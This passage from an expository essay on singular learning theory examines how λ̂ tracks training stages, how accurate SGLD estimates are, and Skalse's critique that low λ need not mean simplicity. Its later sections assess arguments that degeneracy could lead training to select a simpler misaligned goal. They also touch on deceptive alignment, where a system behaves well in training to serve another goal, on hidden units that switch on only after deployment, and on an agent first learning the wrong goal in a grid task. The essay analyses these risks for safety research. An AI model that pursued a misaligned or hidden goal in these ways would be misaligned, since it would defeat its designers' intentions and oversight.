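Larger networks show a similar pattern, though no one knows their exact λ. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked λ̂ in a language model with about three million parameters and in a transformer with about 50,000 that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The researchers divided training into stages at the points where λ̂ levelled off, then looked for changes in each model's behaviour and internal structure.

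For the language model, the first four stages were:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous token, the first part of a circuit for continuing repeated patterns |
| 8,500–17,000 | The rest of that circuit |

They found no significant change in the fifth stage. λ̂ rises over the early stages, as it does in the toy network, but falls in the third. In the regression model, λ̂ rises while the model learns to use the examples in its input, then falls over two long stages, from 40,000 to 320,000 steps. During those two stages, the model keeps improving on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones.

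Hoogland and colleagues trace part of this fall to a layer that rescales the network's internal signals. Many of the layer's weights went to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other parameters. The free energy formula favours a lower λ when the loss stays the same, so such a fall is better evidence for selection by degeneracy than a rise in λ that accompanies a large drop in loss. It isn't proof, because the optimiser might shrink these weights for another reason. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories don't fully account for the falls.

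The stages looked similar in runs with different random seeds, and in the regression model, curvature measures showed them less clearly. λ̂ therefore seems to detect real changes, but it could track development without causing it. Despite the word "Drives" in their title, Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work. Testing it would require changing the degeneracy of the available solutions while keeping their loss and function the same.

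Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments come closer to a comparison at equal loss. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower λ̂ and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This suggests the optimiser's settings affect how degenerate the final solution is. As with the batch-size effects that Mingard and colleagues found, the posterior alone can't explain this trend. The experiments don't show how much posterior mass each solution has, or how often SGD would find it with the settings fixed.

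### Accuracy of λ̂

All these comparisons assume that SGLD samples the region around a trained network well enough. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how quickly the gradient can grow, and that deep linear networks break this limit. The loss of a two-layer network of this kind is a polynomial of degree four, and each extra layer adds two to the degree.

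In the quartic well K = w⁴, an SGLD step with step size s multiplies w by 1 − 2snβw² before adding noise. If w² exceeds 1/(snβ), the step overshoots to a point farther from the minimum, and the next step overshoots by even more. In a quadratic well, the multiplier doesn't depend on w, so a small enough step size prevents this everywhere. A short run in a quartic well may never reach values of w this large, but no step size guarantees that it won't.

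Without a proof, the best check is to compare λ̂ with known values of λ. In their own tests on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues compared λ̂ at randomly generated solutions with the smallest λ of any solution, which is only a lower bound on the λ of a particular solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed solutions whose exact λ they could calculate. They tested networks of up to about 100 million parameters at the most degenerate solutions, but stopped at about 10,000 parameters for more typical solutions because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation.

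Every sampler tested gave an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two versions that adapt the step for each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions in the correct order.

The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers overestimated λ at typical solutions. Either error tends to exaggerate the differences in degeneracy between solutions, and claims about selection rest on those differences.

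For networks with ReLU units, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* compares its sampler with MALA, which uses the full dataset and corrects for error by rejecting some steps. The two samplers gave similar estimates for a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, with 100 to 100,000 examples. This is good evidence that using small batches adds little error in that network. It doesn't show that the estimates are correct, because nobody knows the exact value of λ there. The comparison also used only one temperature, so it doesn't show that λ̂ levels off as the temperature changes.

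Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried their samplers on individual attention heads in a four-layer language model. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent estimates of λ̂ over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly by returning invalid numbers, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. Hoogland and colleagues had used plain SGLD to find their stages. Different seeds gave similar results, so chance sampling failures probably did not produce the stages, but an error that depends on degeneracy would recur with every seed.

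## Does degeneracy determine which functions, and which goals, training selects?

Even if λ̂ were exact and SGD sampled the posterior perfectly, so that training favoured degenerate solutions, we would still need to find out what those solutions do. λ describes a region of weight space, whereas users care about the function a network computes, and AI safety researchers care about the goals a trained system pursues. Inferring a simple function or a particular goal from a low λ requires knowing how weights correspond to functions. Skalse's main objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is that SLT leaves out this correspondence.

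### Low λ and simple functions

Skalse points out that a Bayesian learner's preference among functions depends on its prior over weights and its parameter-function map, and he argues that SLT abstracts away from both. λ does depend on the map, because a different map gives a different K. But Watanabe's theorems apply to every analytic map that meets their conditions, including maps that put complicated functions in the most degenerate regions, so they can't show that a learner prefers simple functions unless we also assume something about its map.

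He makes the same criticism of the λ/n law for the error of Bayesian prediction. He calls it "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because the law shows that the learner does well relative to its own prior, but the theory doesn't show that this prior suits real problems. He adds that calling a function low-λ makes no sense, since the same function can have a low λ in one architecture and a high one in another.

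### Skalse's polynomial

To illustrate the objection, Skalse uses a model with 15 weights that can compute any polynomial of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Skalse originally claimed that f = x⁴ has the lowest λ in this model, although the constant f = 1 is simpler and fits a single data point at (1, 1) equally well. A commenter objected that at f = 1 any of the other 14 weights can vary without changing the function, so the constant must have by far the lowest λ. Skalse agreed and reversed the order of the coefficients, so that x⁴ now has one weight and the constant has five.

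Neither of them calculates λ, and the calculation supports neither claim. If the loss is squared error and the inputs take at least five distinct values, the data determine all five coefficients, and near a solution K behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Each coefficient depends on a separate set of weights, so λ is the sum of the five coefficients' contributions.

If the true value of a coefficient is 0, its term in K is the square of a product, such as (θ₄θ₅θ₆)². Every weight in the product has the ratio 1/2, so the term contributes 1/2 to λ, however many weights the product contains. The term also contributes 1/2 if the true value is 1, because the product has to match one number. So in both versions of the model, λ is 5/2 whether the true function is x⁴ or the constant 1.

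The two functions differ only in their multiplicity, m. A product of k weights that must equal 0 can raise m by as much as k − 1, while a product that must equal 1 does not raise it. In the model as printed above, the largest m is therefore 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 for x⁴ and 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 for the constant. Reversing the coefficients swaps these values. The difference of 4 in m changes the free energy by 4 log log n, or about 9.5 nats at n = 50,000. The commenter's count of free directions is misleading because one can vary each of the 14 weights alone, but not all together.

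With only Skalse's data point, λ doesn't distinguish the functions. The loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, which must equal 1 for an exact fit, and adjusting θ₁ can always bring the sum to 1. The exact solutions form a smooth 14-dimensional surface with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere, and this surface includes parameters for both x⁴ and the constant function.

Which functions on this surface hold the most posterior mass depends on the prior. If each weight has a standard normal prior, a single weight has a typical size (geometric mean) of about 0.5, while a product of five has a typical size of about 0.04. The posterior therefore puts more mass on functions that get most of their value at x = 1 from the coefficient with a single weight. In the reversed model that coefficient belongs to x⁴, so Skalse may well be right about this learner's bias. But the bias comes from the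 prior and the parameter-function map, and it appears in the constant term of the free energy formula.

A smaller example does show that a more complicated function can have a lower λ. Let f = (1 − θ³)x⁴, with θ as the only weight. At θ = 0 this is x⁴, and at θ = 1 it is the zero function. If the true function is x⁴, the error near θ = 0 is proportional to θ³, so K is proportional to θ⁶ and λ = 1/6. If the true function is zero, the error near θ = 1 is approximately proportional to θ − 1, so K is approximately proportional to (θ − 1)² and λ = 1/2.

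Those are two separate learning problems, so x⁴ and zero don't compete for the same posterior. A slightly longer formula makes two functions compete:

f(x) = (1 − θ)x⁴ + θx + θ³(1 − θ).

Suppose every training input is 0 or 1, and the average output equals the input. Then x⁴ (at θ = 0) and x (at θ = 1) both fit perfectly, although at x = 2 the first predicts 16 and the second predicts 2. At either training input the error is θ³(1 − θ), which is close to θ³ near the first solution and close to 1 − θ near the second. λ is again 1/6 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the simpler function x. With unit noise and a flat prior, the posterior odds are about 80 to 1 in favour of x⁴ at a million examples, and they grow like n^(1/3).

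This model satisfies SLT's conditions, and a Bayesian learner using it prefers the more complicated of two functions that fit equally well. Skalse's objection is therefore mathematically correct, although his own example does not establish it. The model does not show whether neural networks behave the same way.

### Why models can generalise and why networks do

In his replies to Skalse, Murfet says he thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, but concedes that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Explaining that would require something specific to neural networks, and the only such results he could list were values or bounds of λ for tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks.

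He still thinks SLT reduces the second puzzle to a more definite one. If one draws a single weight setting from the posterior, its expected test loss is roughly

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the loss at the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit to individual examples varies across the posterior. The question then becomes why neural networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Murfet said that he did not know much about this. Skalse accepted that the reduction is relevant and not trivial, but he expects to learn more by studying the parameter-function map directly.

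Murfet conceded that some people had come away from expository writing on SLT thinking that it explained why neural networks generalise, and that Skalse's complaint about this was fair. Skalse conceded that his polynomial is pathological and that low λ is "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks. His only remaining objection is that the theorems do not establish this correlation, so it has to be assumed separately.

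Vaintrob compares a learner to a photon, which follows the locally fastest route through a medium whether or not that route is the simplest. On this view, predicting which weights a learner finds is valuable even if those weights compute something complicated. This is a fair defence of using λ to predict training, but it doesn't support the claim that low λ explains good generalisation, because that claim depends on a link between low λ and simplicity.

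### Local degeneracy in neural networks

Jesse Hoogland, a researcher who applies SLT to AI safety, argues that the polynomial is unrepresentative because its symmetries are global. Doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ never changes the polynomial the model computes. Neural networks also have local symmetries, which exist only at some weight settings.

His favourite example is a ReLU network with one input, whose output is a line with kinks. If the slope is the same on both sides of a kink, the kink disappears, and the parameter that sets its position can vary without changing the function. A single unit a·ReLU(x − b) shows the effect on λ. If the true function has a kink, the data determine both its position b and the change of slope a, so λ = 1. If the true function is zero, a must be 0, but b can take any value inside the range of inputs, so λ = 1/2. In this case the function with fewer kinks is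 both simpler and more degenerate.

Hoogland expects this pattern to hold much more widely, with loops, conditional statements and other parts of algorithms leaving traces in the geometry of the loss. He also argues that only the relative values of λ within one model matter in deciding between two solutions. Redesigning the model can raise or lower λ for every function at once, just as changing the programming language alters the length of every program by up to a fixed amount.

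These points answer the polynomial example well, but not the one-weight examples above. In those, the degeneracy is local, since it exists at θ = 0 and not at θ = 1, and the comparison is within a single model, yet the relative λ still favours the more complicated function. Skalse replies more generally that the link between simple functions and local degeneracy "completely depends on how you parameterise the functions". Hoogland's argument is therefore evidence about ReLU networks and similar models, and its strength depends on how many kinds of simplicity produce degeneracy as missing kinks do.

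### A truth that a smaller network could produce

Another commenter suggests a way to connect λ to simplicity without studying each kind of function separately. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data, and the model has four. The spare unit lets the model's weights vary without changing its function. For example, the spare unit can copy another unit's input weights and share that unit's output weight in any proportion, or it can have an output weight of zero and arbitrary input weights. The weights would not have this freedom if the data required all four units. So λ is lower when the truth is simple, meaning that a smaller network could have produced it.

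Aoyagi's formula for ReLU networks indicates the size of this effect. With two inputs, one output and units that switch on along different lines, a true function that needs four units has λ = 6.5. One that needs three has λ = 5 at solutions where the spare unit is off for every input. If a three-unit solution and a four-unit solution fitted the same data equally well, the difference of 1.5 would give the three-unit solution an advantage of about 16 nats at 50,000 examples, ignoring constants.

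Skalse asked whether this assumes that the network's bias matches human expectations about the world. The commenter answered that it assumes only that small networks better describe how the world generates data. That is still an assumption about the world and the architecture that has to come from outside SLT, so the distinction makes little difference for Skalse's purposes. The argument also does not cover every architecture. In the two-layer linear networks discussed earlier, λ is lower for simple targets at width 5 but the same for all targets at width 10 and above.

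Skalse's explanation of generalisation has a similar gap. He holds that a network with random weights computes a function f with probability roughly 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. He also holds that training resembles random sampling among the weights that fit the training data. He argues that anyone who assumes this doesn't need the machinery of SLT.

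A commenter showed that half of this claim holds for almost any learner. If f fills a share P(f) of weight space, then anyone who knows the parameter-function map can specify f with about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. C(f) can't exceed this number by more than a constant that depends on the map, so P(f) is at most about 2^(−C(f)) times a constant. A function that needs a thousand bits must be extremely rare, but because this is only an upper bound, a function that needs twenty bits might be just as rare. The same bound applies to polynomial models, which in the commenter's view can still generalise badly. Neural networks must give unusually large shares to the simple functions that matter in practice, and neither SLT nor the bound explains why they do.

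### The argument about goals

The same reasoning raises a concern about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that degeneracy could lead training to select a goal that its designers did not intend. They consider two regions of weight space, one containing a simple but misaligned solution and the other a complex but aligned one. Their argument has five steps, each relying on different assumptions.

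| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Several goals fit the training data about equally well | The data do not settle the goal, or the differences in loss are small |
| Each goal occupies its own region of weight space, with its own λ | Every network in a region pursues the same goal |
| The region with lower λ holds more posterior mass | The conditions of the free energy formula hold, and neither the constant terms nor chance differences in fit outweigh λ log n |
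| Training ends where the posterior mass is | SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner, even when it chooses between separate basins |
| The goal with lower λ is the misaligned one | Low λ goes with simplicity, and misaligned goals are simpler |

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not need the goals to fit equally well. Even if the aligned solution is the only one with the lowest population loss, the free energy formula favours the misaligned one while

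n/log n < Δλ/Δℓ,

where Δλ is the amount by which the aligned solution's λ is higher, and Δℓ is the amount by which its loss per example is lower. They describe the result as getting a simplification of what the designers asked for.

Suppose the misaligned solution's loss is 10⁻⁴ nats per example higher than the aligned solution's, and its λ is lower by 50. The table shows the misaligned solution's free energy advantage, ignoring constants.

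| Examples | Gain from lower λ (nats) | Cost of worse fit (nats) | Net advantage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 576 | 10 | 566 |
| 1 million | 691 | 100 | 591 |
| 5 million | 771 | 500 | 271 |
| 8 million | 795 | 800 | −5 |
| 10 million | 806 | 1,000 | −194 |

The posterior gives more probability to the misaligned solution until the dataset reaches about 8 million examples. A gap of 10⁻⁴ nats means the two solutions differ by about 0.01% in the geometric average probability they give to the data, which an ordinary evaluation could easily miss.

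The crossover is sensitive to terms the calculation leaves out. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume the lower-order terms cancel, but the constants of two solutions in a large network could easily differ by 10,000 nats, as the million-weight example showed. If that difference favoured the misaligned solution, the crossover would move from 8 million to about 110 million examples. If it favoured the aligned solution, that solution would have the higher posterior probability at every sample size in the table.

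Chance also shifts the crossover, by an amount that depends on realizability. If the aligned solution matches the truth exactly, a loss gap of 10⁻⁴ limits the standard deviation of the difference in the two solutions' losses on one example to about 0.014. Over 8 million examples, the total difference then varies by about 40 nats, which moves the crossover by less than half a million examples. If neither solution matches the truth, this limit doesn't apply, and a standard deviation of 0.1 would move the crossover by about three million examples.

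### From the posterior to the goal that training finds

*You Are What You Eat* hypothesises that the solutions SGD favours after t training steps resemble those the posterior favours at some sample size that grows with t. If so, training would favour the misaligned solution for a period and might stay at it.

As evidence, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that infer a linear rule from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a solution that generalises, which had the lower λ̂, and later converged to one that memorises. The hypothesis predicts this order, but networks could also produce it by learning easy patterns first. The more degenerate solution was the one that generalised, so a preference for low λ need not be harmful.

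The distance between solutions also matters. Murfet told Filan that when two solutions are very different and far apart in weight space, the posterior's preference is hard to turn into a prediction about training, because the outcome then depends on the whole path. He is more hopeful about cases where a network can take one of two small steps, one to a simpler solution and the other to a more accurate one. The choice between an aligned and a misaligned model that share nearly all their abilities and differ in a few components might be one. If the two goals belong to separated basins, the initial weights and early training may instead determine which one the network learns.

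The last step in the table has the least direct support. *You Are What You Eat* argues that human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a shortcut that works on most training inputs should need fewer effective parameters. The argument is plausible, but λ measures how precisely training must set a network's weights, not how long a goal's description is. A network that already represents human values in order to predict text might need few further adjustments to act on them. In another network, a shortcut that sounds simple might require many weights to be set precisely. This is Skalse's objection applied to goals instead of functions.

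The paper is a position paper and does not measure λ for an aligned and a misaligned solution to the same task. It notes that Hubinger and colleagues discuss deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to serve a different goal, in similar terms. They point out that many ways of generalising are consistent with the training data, so the biases of training matter. This does not show that a deceptive solution would be more degenerate than an honest one. Skalse also thinks these biases matter for goals. He considers it fairly likely that differences between architectures strongly affect whether a model learns goal-directed behaviour in a given training set-up, and he attributes such differences to the parameter-function map.

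### Goals that share one region

The free energy formula compares regions around points in weight space, but many different weight settings could produce the same goal, perhaps in regions far apart. The goal's total posterior mass is the sum over those regions. A goal with a higher λ than another in every region could still have more total posterior mass at a realistic sample size if it occupied far more regions.

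Conversely, one region can contain several goals. Suppose an agent scores outcomes by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures what its designers want and x₂ measures something else, but x₁ = x₂ on every training example. The data then determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, which should equal 1. The excess loss is proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so λ is 1/2 at every solution. The agent pursues the intended goal if its weights are (1, 0) and the substitute if they are (0, 1), and both settings lie on the same line of perfect solutions.

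More data of the same kind never separates them. With a standard normal prior on both weights, the posterior for w₁ approaches a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.7. Half of the posterior mass gives more weight to the intended feature and half to the substitute, however large n is. The degeneracy here leaves the goal undetermined, and λ can't select between the two.

Lucius, a critic of SLT in the online discussion *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, raises the same difficulty. The theory does not specify which weight settings count as the same hypothesis. It treats all the settings that remain in the posterior after training as one hypothesis, although some might behave quite differently on inputs outside the training data. He suggests grouping weight settings that produce the same hidden representations on the training data,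 not just the same outputs. This would separate two networks that reach the same answers by different internal methods. The grouping would not help in the example above, which has no hidden representations to compare.

Alexander, who defends SLT in the same discussion, replies that under weak conditions the prior has almost no effect on λ. That is correct, but when several goals have the same λ, the prior determines how much posterior mass each one has.

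The same limitation affects arguments about hidden behaviour. Suppose some units are off on every training input and would switch on only after deployment. Small changes to the weights that carry their outputs do not affect the training loss, so those weights add nothing to λ. This is true whether the units would later do something harmful, useful or meaningless, so degeneracy can explain why training leaves them alone but doesn't favour any particular hidden goal.

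λ could help to choose between goals when they depend on different mechanisms that are active during training. A network might, for instance, solve a task by tracking an object or by memorising where the object usually is, and these mechanisms could have different values of λ on the training data. Their behaviour elsewhere would then follow from which mechanism had won. The argument about goals is most convincing in cases like this, where behaviour in new situations is a by-product of something that the training loss does constrain.

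### Agents that produce their own training data

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reinforcing the actions that lead to reward. The agent's behaviour influences what it experiences, which breaks the assumption that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. *You Are What You Eat* listed this as an unsolved problem in 2025. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, mentioned earlier, partly solves it by extending the free energy formula.

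The paper replaces the loss with regret, G(w), which is the expected reward of the best available policy (a rule for choosing actions) minus that of the policy with weights w. Each example is a whole episode produced by some earlier policy w_i. To estimate the regret of a different policy w, the method multiplies the episode's regret by the ratio of the probabilities that w and w_i give to its actions. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the method doesn't need them. Averaging over n episodes gives an estimate G_n(w), and the generalised posterior is proportional to exp(−n·G_n(w))φ(w), where φ(w) is the prior.

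The episodes can come from different policies, and so from different distributions, but the theorem treats them as independent and the sequence of earlier policies as fixed in advance. In actual training, each policy depends on what happened in earlier episodes, and the theory does not model this feedback. The probability ratios can also be extreme. If w is 10% more likely than w_i to take each action in an episode of 100 actions, the ratio for that episode is about 14,000, and a few such episodes can dominate the average.

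The trade-off between fit and λ also depends on the units of reward. In supervised learning, the loss is a log likelihood and has a natural scale, but rewards have none. Doubling all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged but has the same effect on the posterior as doubling n. In the earlier example, with regret in place of loss, this doubling would lower the crossover from 8 million to 4 million episodes. Predicting which policy a real agent will learn would therefore require an independent way to set the reward scale.

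In the small accompanying experiment, an agent first learns the wrong goal. The agent moves around a grid to reach a piece of cheese. In about a third of the training episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The agent first learns to move up and left with equal probability. It then heads reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it can. It goes straight to the cheese only in the last stage. At each transition, regret falls sharply and λ̂ rises.

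The theory predicts this order, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The middle stage shows how a goal that works often enough can appear before the intended one. But regret falls at every transition, so learning easy improvements first would again produce the same order. A more direct test of the claim about goals would be to give the agent two goals with equal regret but different λ, and count how often training finds each.
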